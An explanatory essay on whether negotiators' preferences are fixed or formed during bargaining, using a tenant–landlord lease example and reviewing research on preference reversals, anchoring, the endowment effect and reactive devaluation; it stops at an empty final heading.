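# Preferences that form and change during negotiation

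## What it means to have a fixed utility function in a negotiation

Economists, and computer scientists who build software to bargain on people's behalf, usually assume that each party arrives at a negotiation with settled preferences and exchanges offers to try to satisfy them. Malhotra and Bazerman (2008), in *Psychological Influence in Negotiation*, trace this assumption to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on game theory in the 1940s. They complain that even later psychological researchers, who found many errors in how negotiators reason, still treated negotiators' preferences as given.

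Some psychologists and economists doubt that negotiators have fixed utility functions. They think people often form a preference only when a choice arises (a constructed preference), while the older view is that people find a preference they already had (a discovered one). If they are right, the offers in a negotiation may help form the preferences that the negotiation is meant to satisfy. *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004) reported that people bargaining over a student loan came to like their own proposals more after making them. The dispute matters to anyone who bargains through a representative. A software agent that negotiates for a person, its principal, normally works from a description of that person's preferences, and the description becomes outdated if bargaining changes those preferences.

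### Issues, offers and a number for every deal

Gimpel's *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* describes an experiment in which a tenant and a landlord negotiate a lease. They can negotiate the monthly rent, an elevator and a balcony, while everything else about the flat stays the same. (The landlord might have several similar flats, only some of which have an elevator or a balcony.) Each item under negotiation is called an issue, and an offer gives a value for every issue, such as €480 a month, with elevator, without balcony. In the usual set-up for automated negotiation, which *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) follows, the two sides take turns making offers until they agree or a deadline passes.

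A utility function is a rule that gives every possible agreement a number, higher for agreements the person prefers. Suppose the tenant's is, in euros a month:

u = 40 (if there is an elevator) + 30 (if there is a balcony) + (500 − rent)

The elevator is worth €40 a month to the tenant and the balcony €30. A lease's score is the value of its amenities plus €500 minus the rent. A flat with only the elevator at €480 scores 40 + 20 = 60, one with both amenities at €520 scores 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, and one with neither at €430 scores 70, so she would take the flat with neither.

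She also has an outside option, which is what she gets if the talks fail. Suppose it is another flat, with a balcony but no elevator, at €490. That flat scores 40, so her reservation value is 40 and she should refuse any lease that scores less. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) defines the reservation value as the utility an agent receives without an agreement. Gimpel (2007), in *Preferences in Negotiations*, gives the older version for a single price, the point beyond which a negotiator would rather have no deal. With several issues, the price limit depends on the other terms. The tenant's limit is €460 for a flat with neither amenity, €500 with the elevator and €530 with both.

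The landlord has a utility function too. Suppose it is the rent minus the monthly cost of the amenities, which is €10 for the elevator and €45 for the balcony. If he and the tenant are about to settle on a bare flat at €450, they can both do better by adding the elevator and raising the rent to €475. Her score rises from 50 to 65, and he collects €25 more at a cost of €10. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Adding the balcony offers no such gain, because it costs him more than it is worth to her. This all depends on the weights being right. If the elevator were worth only €5 to the tenant, the same change would cut her score from 50 to 30.

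Functions of this kind are additive: score each issue separately, then sum. The general form in the software literature is

$$U(\omega)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,V_j(v_j)$$

where ω is the offer, v_j is the value it names for issue j, V_j turns that value into a score between 0 and 1, and the weights w_j sum to 1. The tenant's function fits this form once the possible rents have limits. If rent can run from €400 to €530, the three issues span 130, 40 and 30 euros, 200 in all, and her weights are 0.65 for rent, 0.20 for the elevator and 0.15 for the balcony. These weights depend on the limits. With rents up to €600 the weight on rent would rise to about 0.74, although she would make every choice exactly as before, so a changed weight in a program's records need not mean a changed preference.

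A utility function can be fixed without being additive. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) starts with the additive case (yes-or-no issues plus a payment, as in the lease), then covers functions in which the value of one item depends on which others come with it. A tenant might care less about a balcony if there is no elevator to carry her plants up. An observer who assumed her preferences were additive could see her value the balcony differently in two packages and think her preferences had changed, even if they were stable. Movius and Wilson, in *How We Feel about the Deal*, recommend that researchers also ask negotiators to rank whole packages, which would reveal such interactions.

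### What "fixed" requires

A fixed utility function gives each lease the same number before, during and after bargaining, whatever offers the parties make. A lease at €480 with the elevator scores 60 when the tenant first reads the advertisement, and it still scores 60 whether the landlord has since offered her the elevator five times or never. The trade-offs must stay the same, but the absolute numbers don't matter, since adding 100 to all of them would change no choice. At every stage, the tenant should be indifferent between having the elevator at €480 and doing without it at €440.

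A tenant's reservation value and behavior can change a lot while her utility function stays fixed. If somebody else rents the flat she was keeping in reserve, and her next best choice scores only 10, her reservation value falls from 40 to 10. She will now pay up to €530 for a flat with an elevator and no balcony, where she would have stopped at €500. An observer would see a much more accommodating tenant, even though she values every flat the same as before.

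### Four changes that look alike

Suppose that on Monday the tenant prefers a flat without an elevator at €435, which scores 65, to one with an elevator at €480, which scores 60. During the week, the landlord includes the elevator in every offer. On Friday he offers the flat without it at €435, but she turns him down and asks for the elevator. Her refusal has at least four possible explanations.

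She may be bluffing. If so, she still prefers the cheaper flat and only says otherwise, hoping that a show of attachment to the elevator will bring the rent down further. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list familiar phrases ("It's my final offer", "That's my bottom line") and warn that this sort of bluffing can lose a negotiator profitable deals. The same problem occurs between machines. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of two cars at an intersection. Each can tell from the other's lane where it is heading, but not how much getting there is worth to it, so an agent asked to declare that worth may gain by misstating it.

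Or she learned on Wednesday that the flat without an elevator is on the fifth floor, not the second as she had supposed. The offer on Friday is the same as it would have been on Monday, but she now knows that it describes a worse flat. She can also learn from the other side's offers. If the landlord gives way on the balcony without any argument, she may start to suspect that it overlooks a main road. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 for explaining changed choices this way wherever possible. Gimpel summarises their position as saying that when a person's choices change over time, either their information or their means have changed, and their preferences have not.

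A third possibility is that she now expects a better deal. The landlord has cut his price twice in two days, and she thinks she can get the elevator for €450, which would score 90. Negotiation teachers use the word "aspiration" for the result a party aims for. Her aspiration has gone up, so it makes sense for her to refuse a lease that scores 65 and wait. If the landlord convinced her that the only leases left were the €435 one and the €480 one, she would take the €435 one, as on Monday.

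Finally, she may come to value the same terms differently. She has learned nothing new about the flats, expects no better offer and has nobody to impress. Asked in private to make a final choice between the two leases, she picks the one with the elevator at €480. The elevator must now be worth at least €45 a month to her, up from €40 on Monday. This is a preference change in the strict sense, and it is the only one of the four cases that contradicts a fixed utility function.

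Malhotra and Bazerman draw a similar distinction from the persuader's point of view. They note that most influence tactics in the research literature work by changing incentives (a promise, a threat) or information (an argument). They use the term "psychological influence" only for attempts to make a proposal more attractive without changing either. If such an attempt succeeds, and the target isn't agreeing just to be polite, the target's preferences have changed.

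A record of offers and refusals cannot by itself distinguish the four cases, because the tenant's behaviour on Friday is the same in each. Making the choice private and final removes most of the reason to bluff or hold out. Learning is harder to exclude, because even if a researcher gives all participants the same facts about the flats, they may still draw conclusions from what the landlord offers.

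### Reference points, and the price of giving something up

The leading explanation of how offers could change preferences relies on the reference point, the level on an issue from which a person counts gains and losses. A tenant who has come to expect an elevator will experience a lease without one as a loss, while a tenant who never expected one will experience a lease with it as a gain. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, a tendency called loss aversion that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. Gimpel proposes that offers raise expectations, which move reference points, and that the person then demands more for giving up what she had begun to count on. He calls this the attachment effect. A rise in aspiration is consistent with a fixed utility function if it only makes a negotiator wait, but on this account it may also change her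 preferences.

A change in bargaining position is easy to confuse with a change in preferences, as Gimpel's opening illustration shows. On the eleventh day of the Camp David talks in 1978, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, threatened to leave. According to Jimmy Carter, who was mediating, Sadat's advisers had warned him that if Egypt signed an agreement with the United States alone, Israel would later treat those terms as the starting point for any further talks. As Gimpel says, this illustrates how reference levels can arise inside a negotiation. But the advisers feared that Israel would gain a stronger bargaining position, which was a reasonable fear even if nobody's valuation of the terms changed. Gimpel himself separates such open calculation from the unconscious effect he set out to study.

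Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give something up, and willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would pay to get it. If the tenant holds a lease with an elevator at €480, her WTA for the elevator is the smallest rent cut for which she would give it up. If she holds a lease without an elevator at €440, her WTP is the largest rent increase she would accept to get an elevator. Under the fixed function above, both are €40. If she is loss averse, her WTA exceeds her WTP because she counts giving up the elevator as a loss. This gap does not prove that bargaining changes preferences, because she could have a stable rule that gives extra weight to losses measured from what she already owns. The stronger claim about negotiation is that an offer shifts the point from which she measures gains and losses, even though it transfers nothing to her.

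### Why experimenters hand out payoff tables

Many laboratory studies of bargaining assign participants' preferences with a payoff table instead of asking what they want. The economist Vernon Smith called this "induced value" and explained the reasoning in *Experimental economics* (1976) and again in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980). Its main premise is that a person given a free choice between more money and less will take more. The experimenter promises a buyer R(q) in cash for acquiring q units of some meaningless commodity. At a price p per unit, the buyer keeps R(q) − pq, and does best by buying until the cash for one more unit equals its price, or R′(q) = p. The experimenter can therefore work out the buyer's demand at every price from R alone, however much or little the buyer enjoys money, provided more is better.

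For the lease, a researcher could pay each participant who plays the tenant 40 cents for an elevator, 30 cents for a balcony and one cent for every euro of rent below 500. Even a participant who lives on the ground floor and has never thought about elevators would then have a reason to bargain for one. With a payment table for each role, the researcher can work out which agreements are Pareto improvements and how much more the pair could have earned. Tests of AI systems use the same method. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale as buyer and seller, with private weights that the experimenters draw at random.

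The drawback of this control is that the table sets in advance what an elevator is worth. A participant does not have to imagine the stairs or decide how much rent they would justify, so she forms no preference that anyone could observe. If she turns down a contract that pays 65 cents in favour of one that pays 60, the researcher will record a mistake, measured against a function that the researcher wrote. She may have grown attached to the elevator, and a study could detect that attachment as a refusal that loses her money, but it could not show her arriving at a valuation of her own. Steady behaviour in such a study is no evidence of steady preferences either, since the cash values stay the same throughout.

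Smith warned that participants may also care about things the table does not capture, including the effort of deciding, the outcome for its own sake and what other people earn. Bargaining adds others. In *What do People Value when they Negotiate*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu collected twenty categories, which negotiation theorists sorted into feelings about the material outcome, the self, the process and the relationship. These values can shift during an induced-value experiment, but they are not valuations of the rent or the elevator.

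To observe preferences forming, a researcher has to let participants bring their own values, which means the researcher doesn't know what those values were at the start. Gimpel did not ask participants for their preferences both before and after bargaining, because he held that one cannot reliably elicit the same person's preferences more than once. Instead, he randomly assigned students to software landlords that made different series of offers, and arranged for the students to end up with the same contract. Only then did he ask what rent reduction they would accept for losing the elevator or the balcony. If bargaining does not change preferences, the groups' average answers should differ only by chance. Because the method compares groups, it cannot identify which students changed their minds. The students' answers also had no consequences for them, since the flat was imaginary and the only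 reward, a €50 prize drawn by lottery, did not depend on what they chose.

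## Experiments on how people value things outside negotiation

Gimpel asked whether a landlord's offers change how much a tenant values an elevator. Other researchers had already spent decades on the simpler question of whether people have firm valuations when nobody is bargaining with them. If the price a person puts on a mug depends on how an experimenter asks for it, the price a tenant puts on an elevator could well depend on the landlord's offers. It would be harder to see why a few offers should change that price if people's valuations were firm.

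The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects the answer. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson attributed part of this to how people save effort. A person can compare two options feature by feature, add up the merits of each, or reject any option that fails some test, and which shortcut is convenient depends on the task. However, Fischhoff expected people to have firm answers on familiar matters and to improvise on unfamiliar ones.

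The economist Charles Plott proposed the opposite view, called the "discovered preference hypothesis", in the 1990s. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice to act on them. In his account, people choose impulsively at first in an unfamiliar setting, and their choices become more consistent once they have repeated the task, seen the results and had something at stake. Itamar Simonson, who studies marketing, raised a different objection to the constructive view in 2008. He thought its experiments were good at detecting only the influence of context, and he argued that people also have inherent preferences, such as a disposition to like a product that nobody has invented yet. Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and Payne replied that constructed preferences can be stable, because a person may build a preference partly from long-held values, then remember it and use it again.

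After that reply, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, but they still expect practice to have different effects. Practice should reduce the effect of arbitrary influences on people's first answers if people are discovering preferences they already have, but it may only make them more settled in those answers if they are constructing their preferences.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

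Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

In one experiment, 173 male undergraduates saw pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and said which bet they would rather play. In one pair, both bets were worth about $3.95 on average. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Across six pairs, they chose the safe bet 51 percent of the time but priced it higher only 12 percent of the time. When a student had chosen the safe bet, he later asked more for the long shot in 83 percent of cases. A fixed utility function can't produce this pattern, because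 a student's selling price should be the sum of money he likes exactly as much as the bet, so both tasks should rank the bets the same way.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the reversals. Their model assumed that each person has one true ranking of the two bets, that a share p of the true rankings favour the safe bet, and that people sometimes report the wrong answer when choosing or pricing. Under this model, the pattern of answers determines p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. The three experiments required values between about 0.27 and 0.32, so no rate of random error fits the data. The reversals also went mostly in one direction. In the first experiment, 83 percent of the students never chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher.

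In the third experiment, only 14 men took part, and they played the bets for real on a roulette wheel. Each man received long instructions and went through the bets three times, with only his third answers binding. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random counteroffer for each bet. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the man's price, the man sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, he played it. His price determined whether he sold the bet but not how much he received for it, so he had no reason to misstate it. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, and several experiments below rely on it. Six men reversed their preferences every time they could, and five more did so sometimes.

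The experimenter then tried to persuade these eleven to change their answers. Six did so easily. He told the other five how he could take their money. Suppose a man values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. The man buys the long shot from the experimenter for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, and sells that back for $4. He has lost $2 and owns nothing, and the experimenter can start again. After hearing this, three more men changed their answers, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

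To explain the reversals, Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downward, usually too little, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting number. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets and buying prices, supports this. A bigger prize on the long shot led more people to bid more for it, but had almost no relation to which bet they chose. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not bids. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

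In 1979 David Grether and Plott tried to make the effect disappear. They listed every explanation they could think of that would leave economic theory intact, and designed their experiments to rule these out. The list included weak incentives, confusion about the task, and the fact that earlier experimenters had been psychologists. Students who chose the safe bet reversed their preference 56 percent of the time when the bets were imaginary and 70 percent of the time when they played for money.

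Markets and repetition reduced preference reversals, which Grether and Plott's changes of method had left intact. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared market and non-market settings and varied incentives, repetition and feedback, and Collins and James (2015) credit that work with the reduction. Plott's hypothesis predicts this result, but the evidence for it is weaker because bidders may have been copying the market's values instead of finding their own.

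### Prices that follow a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested how people value ordinary products, which are more familiar than gambles. 55 business students were shown six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The purchases could be real, under a procedure like Lichtenstein and Slovic's.

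Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth $16, even though the digits should have been irrelevant. Psychologists call a number that pulls an answer toward itself an anchor. At the same time, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the lesser one. The paper's title refers to this combination of wide disagreement about amounts and near agreement about order.

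The other experiments used an unpleasant noise, played over headphones, instead of goods. Nobody knows the market price of an unpleasant noise, and the researchers could let people hear it before they priced it, so unfamiliarity with the product could not explain the results. In one experiment, some of the 132 participants first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest considered no price. They then stated the least they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. Those who had started from 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had started from 10. Everyone asked for more for longer noises, in much the same proportions. The groups' prices did not converge over the nine rounds, even though participants had just heard the noise.

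People's first valuations strongly affected their later ones. When Ariely and colleagues raised the stakes tenfold, some people priced 100, 300 and 600 seconds of noise in that order, and others priced them in reverse. People asked for $5.16 to hear the 600-second noise if they priced it first and $7.15 if they priced it last. In another experiment, everyone was given the same three anchors (10, 50 and 90 cents, each with a different noise) in rising or falling order. For the third noise, people who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, even though their latest anchor was 10 cents. People who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, even though their latest anchor was 90 cents. The order should not have mattered if people had treated the anchors as information about the noise. Ariely and colleagues infer that people's first valuations are only loosely determined, and that people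 then fit later valuations to them.

Ariely and colleagues also ran a market in which groups of six to eight people bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening to noises. The three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the payment. The average payment was 8 cents a noise in groups that had started from 10 cents and 59 cents in groups that had started from a dollar. In seven of the eight groups, bids converged over the rounds, but each group converged around its own arbitrary level. This poses a difficulty for the discovery view, because someone who watched only one group might have concluded that its members had found out what the noise was worth to them. Ariely and colleagues point out that the bidders in Grether and Cox's auctions had also adjusted toward the market price.

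When participants ranked the noise among other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, their rankings did not depend on the anchor. So they may have disliked the noise equally and differed only in how they converted that dislike into dollars. But the effect also occurs without money. In the last experiment, people traded the noise against a drink of Gatorade and vinegar. One group first considered whether they would prefer the middle-sized drink to one minute of noise, and the other considered three minutes. The longest noise they would accept to avoid drinking averaged 82 seconds in the first group and 162 in the second. The anchor had changed how much of one unpleasant thing people would accept to avoid another, which is much closer to the judgment a tenant makes when she weighs a balcony against an elevator.

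In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same researchers reported cases in which people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. Students who had first considered paying to hear a professor read poetry were more willing to attend for free than students who had first considered being paid to attend.

### Attempts to repeat the anchoring result

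These results have not held up well in the form Ariely and colleagues reported. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects with ordinary market goods and none with simple lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2013) returned to the annoying noise in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and again questioned the result. They also warned that a striking first finding is often false when the studies are small and many teams are looking, and that a few independent replications greatly improve the odds of telling whether it is true.

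Their own replication gives reason to doubt that the effect is as large as first reported, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent. The research-methods blog Data Colada calculated an effect of 0.94 standard deviations in the original and 0.26 in the replication. However, the replication's margin of error extended up to 0.64, which would be a sizable effect. Nearly half of the valuations in the replication were 10 cents or less, which makes even a doubling from 3 cents to 6 hard to detect.

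Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes from research on anchoring of every kind. They found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stays large after correcting for failed studies that went unpublished. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number and when participants have money at stake. The social security experiments had both features, so this evidence gives little reason to expect prices to triple in them. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, report that anchors reliably shift guesses about facts, while studies of what people would pay have given inconsistent results.

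*Anchoring in payment* reports sixteen field studies, with nearly 22,000 people, of "pay what you want" pricing, in which the buyer sets the price. Suggested amounts changed what people paid, and low suggestions had a larger effect than high ones. These payments don't quite measure how much buyers value what they buy, though, because a buyer who would pay $10 if she had to may choose to pay $2, and she may take the suggestion as a sign of what is decent.

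It seems likely that anchors can change the price a person puts on something, but by much less than the keyboard figures imply, and perhaps hardly at all when the number is plainly random. There is less dispute that people's answers are orderly, which matters to anyone who measures preferences. An interviewer may find that a person wants more money to hear a longer noise, or would pay more for a better wine, but this doesn't show that the amounts themselves mean anything.

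### Owning a mug

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) studied the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. They first ran an induced-value market, a design Vernon Smith had used, in which 44 Cornell University students traded tokens whose cash value the researchers had set for each student. The students traded the tokens about as often as theory predicts. The researchers then gave half the students a coffee mug each and opened a market for mugs. Because they had assigned the mugs at random, about half of the 22 mugs should have been sold to students who valued them more. Over four rounds, the numbers of trades were 4, 1, 2 and 2. The typical owner wanted $5.25, and the typical buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. Confusion about how to trade is an unlikely explanation for the low number of mug trades, because the same students had traded tokens as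 predicted.

A further experiment included a group of "choosers", who owned nothing and decided, at a range of prices, whether to take a mug or the money. Owners faced the same two outcomes, going home with a mug or with cash, but the median owner would not sell for less than $7.12. The median chooser switched to cash at $3.12, close to the $2.87 that buyers would pay. Thaler called this the endowment effect, and loss aversion is the usual explanation.

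The best evidence that the endowment effect is not a fixed trait comes from people who trade for a living. In an experiment at a sports-card show, reported in 2003, List gave each visitor one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have accepted. About 45 percent of dealers did, but only a fifth to a quarter of ordinary collectors. Experienced collectors behaved more like the dealers. People who were never attached to their possessions might be the ones who trade more, so List later induced some people to trade more and found that the effect weakened.

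The gap also depends on the experimental procedure. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained participants in the pricing method, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and the gap for mugs disappeared. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task. Other economists later pointed out that a gap remained for the lotteries used as practice, even though participants had received the same training, so misunderstanding is an incomplete explanation.

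The dealers are the strongest evidence for Plott's view, but they may not have discovered what they like. They hold cards as stock, and may instead have learned to see every card as something to exchange. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold for resale. A tenant who signs a lease every few years gets little practice in seeing a flat that way, and she plans to live in it.

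### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956, Jack Brehm tested whether choosing a product changes how much people value it. He asked 225 women students to rate eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, and then let most of them pick one of two to keep. When they rated the products again, they rated the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower, especially if their first ratings of the two had been close. Women who received a product without choosing it showed no such divergence. Brehm drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which conflicting beliefs make people uncomfortable. The rejected radio's good points conflict with the decision to reject it, and a person can ease the discomfort by deciding that the radio was not very good.

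For half a century psychologists ran variants of this design. Then Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) proved that it would show the same divergence in people whose preferences never change. Suppose a woman's liking for each of two posters is fixed, at v, and that each rating equals v plus some random error. She gives both posters a 5 the first time. A tie in the ratings need not be a tie in liking, and perhaps she really likes one at 6 and the other at 4. Offered a choice, she takes the one she likes. The second time, new errors average out to zero and her ratings average 6 and 4. The posters have moved apart by two points, and the only thing that has changed is what the researcher knows. In general, for posters that tie on the first rating,

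$$E[\text{spread}] = E[v_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{rejected}}]$$

and this is above zero whenever people tend to choose what they like. To demonstrate the problem, Chen and Risen had some participants rate everything twice before choosing. The later choice could not have caused the earlier change in ratings, but the "effect" appeared anyway.

Researchers have since found ways around the artefact. One is to subtract the spread in a group that chooses after both ratings from the spread in a group that chooses between the first rating and the second. Another is to use a choice that can't reveal what people already like. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed by too quickly to read, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. People rated a destination higher after being told they had chosen it, but not when a computer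 had chosen for them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Enisman and colleagues covered 43 studies with designs of this sort and estimated the effect at about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing something does seem to make people like it more, but by less than the older experiments suggested.

### From a price for a mug to the terms of a lease

Together, the preference reversals, the mug experiments and the corrected choice studies make it hard to maintain that every valuation exists before someone asks for it. But they do not show that people can be led to any valuation, since nobody got people to prefer the worse wine or to ask for less money to listen to a longer noise.

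A negotiator, however, needs more than a consistent ranking of options. The tenant in the lease example may be sure that she prefers an elevator to a balcony, and both to neither, at any given rent. To choose between a flat with an elevator at €480 and one without at €435, she also needs to know whether the elevator is worth €45 a month to her. Anchors and ownership affect such amounts. If one person asked what the elevator was worth to her after mentioning €20, and another asked after mentioning €80, they might write down different utility functions for her, each of them consistent.

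These experiments did not test whether a landlord could shift the amount by making offers. The anchors came from social security numbers or from an experimenter with nothing to gain, and the mugs were gifts. The tenant may learn something from a landlord's offer, as she could not from her own social security number, but she may also distrust it because the landlord wants something. The offer could therefore have a larger effect than a random number, a smaller one, or one in the opposite direction.

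## Studies of how being offered a proposal changes its value

A landlord's offer could also make a tenant value the offered thing less, although Gimpel expected her to grow attached to an elevator once the landlord had included it in an offer. The best-known studies of offers found that people think less of a proposal when it comes from the other side, which Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford University, and his colleagues called reactive devaluation. Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, describe it as a tendency to devalue compromises and concessions once they have been offered, especially by an adversary. They list it among the reasons disputes persist even when both sides can see the outline of a deal that would leave them better off.

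If the tenant thinks less of a lease when the landlord proposes it than when she read the same terms in an advertisement, either her utility function or her beliefs about the flat have changed. Most of the debate about reactive devaluation is over which one changed.

### The same plan from Reagan and from Gorbachev

In 1986 Constance Stillinger, Michael Epelbaum, Dacher Keltner and Ross surveyed Americans about a plan for deep cuts in the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Everyone heard the same terms, but the researchers told some people that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from neutral analysts, and others that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, its real author. Ross (1995) reports in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* that 90 percent of those who thought the plan was Reagan's judged it even-handed or good for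 the United States, compared with 80 percent of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44 percent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's.

The main objection to reading this as a change of preference is that an adversary's offer is evidence. The researchers had asked whom the plan would help, which is a question of fact, and few members of the public could work out the answer from a short description. Gorbachev had experts who could, and he would presumably avoid a plan that hurt his own side. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment a careful person should make:

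$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid G)}{P(\text{good}\mid G)}=\frac{P(G\mid\text{bad})}{P(G\mid\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}$$

Here G means that Gorbachev proposed the plan, "bad" means that it would hurt the United States, and "good" means that it would not. Suppose a woman who hears the analysts' version thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the plan is bad, which is odds of 0.25, and that Gorbachev is five times as likely to propose a bad plan as a good one. On hearing that the plan is his, she should raise the odds to 1.25, or a probability of about 56 percent. That happens to equal the share of people in the survey who did not call Gorbachev's plan even-handed or good. The match doesn't show how anyone reasoned, because one person's probability isn't the same as a share of a group. But it does show that distrust alone could produce a drop as large as the one from 80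 to 44 percent, even if people's wishes for their country never changed.

### Offers from a single source

The researchers' second survey removes part of this difficulty, because both of its plans would have come from the same source. Stanford students were pressing the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa, then under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises. Under one, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military. Under the other, a committee would monitor progress against apartheid, and if it was dissatisfied after two years, the university would sell all its shares in companies doing business there.

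Students were less likely to rank the immediate, partial sale as a bigger concession than the deadline plan if they had heard that the university was about to adopt the partial sale. Of the students who had heard this, 40 percent ranked the partial sale as the bigger concession, compared with 69 percent of those who had heard nothing about the university's intentions and 85 percent of those who had heard that it was about to adopt the deadline plan.

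Distrust of the university can't explain this by itself, since it should have counted against both plans. But students could still infer something from which plan the university picked. In the lease example, the elevator costs the landlord €10 a month and the balcony €45. A tenant who didn't know these costs could guess that he offered the elevator because it was cheaper for him. She would then be right to call the balcony the bigger concession, though the elevator would still be worth €40 a month to her. The Stanford students were also asked about the size of a concession, and they could reasonably have thought that the university would not offer a plan that required it to give up much.

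Campaigners may also have had a tactical reason to call whatever was on offer a small concession, since praising it would have eased the pressure on the university. This is the same problem as the tenant's possible bluff about the elevator, and it affects any survey of people in the middle of a dispute.

Stillinger and colleagues also tested the effect in the laboratory, where participants negotiated with a confederate, someone working for the experimenters who posed as the other party. Ross himself described the effect there as small. This deserves some weight, because a face-to-face exchange is much closer to ordinary bargaining than a questionnaire about Gorbachev is. The laboratory also has an advantage over a natural dispute, because confederates follow instructions and their choice of offer is no evidence of what they would mind giving up. Participants don't know this, so they can still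 draw the usual conclusions from the offer.

The university eventually announced a divestment plan of its own. The researchers surveyed students about the plan before the announcement, when it was only a possibility, and again afterward. Students thought less of the plan once it was official. The proposal and the stakes were both real this time, but students may have changed their minds for reasons other than the plan's new status. They may have heard campaign leaders criticize it, and they had learned that the university would go no further. A student who had thought of partial divestment as a step toward full divestment could reasonably be disappointed by that. The study also lacked a comparable group of students who heard no announcement, which an experiment would have included.

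### Israeli and Palestinian peace plans

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) applied the arms survey's method to a conflict that the respondents were living through. In the first study, Israeli Jews read a real peace plan written by Israelis and judged it less favorably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from Israel's own government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs read a Palestinian plan, and both groups rated it lower when they believed it came from the other side.

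The second study also compared Jewish "hawks", who favor a harder line toward the Palestinians, with "doves", who favor a softer one. The Israeli government was dovish at the time. Hawks thought a proposal attributed to it was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but doves did not. Arab respondents also thought such a proposal was relatively bad for their own side and good for the other. Simple hostility to outsiders cannot explain the difference between hawks and doves, because both belonged to the same nation as the supposed author. One would expect this difference if people consider whose interests the author has at heart, and hawks doubted that their own government had theirs.

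These results make it less likely that the arms survey's finding was peculiar to the Cold War, but they do not answer the objection. A peace plan has consequences that no reader can calculate, so an Israeli who believes that Palestinian negotiators understand those consequences has reason to treat their authorship as a warning. But the first study shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Israelis had actually written the plan, so participants who rated it lower because they thought it was Palestinian were guarding against a danger that its real origin gave them no reason to suspect.

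A related experiment varied the other side's reaction to a proposal but kept its author the same. In *The Effect of News Coverage Concerning the Opponents' Reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. They rated the concession more highly if they read that the Palestinians had rejected it than if they read that the Palestinians had accepted it. These readers were not being offered or denied anything themselves, and they seem to have treated the Palestinians' approval as a sign that Israel was giving away too much.

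### When the inference is a mistake

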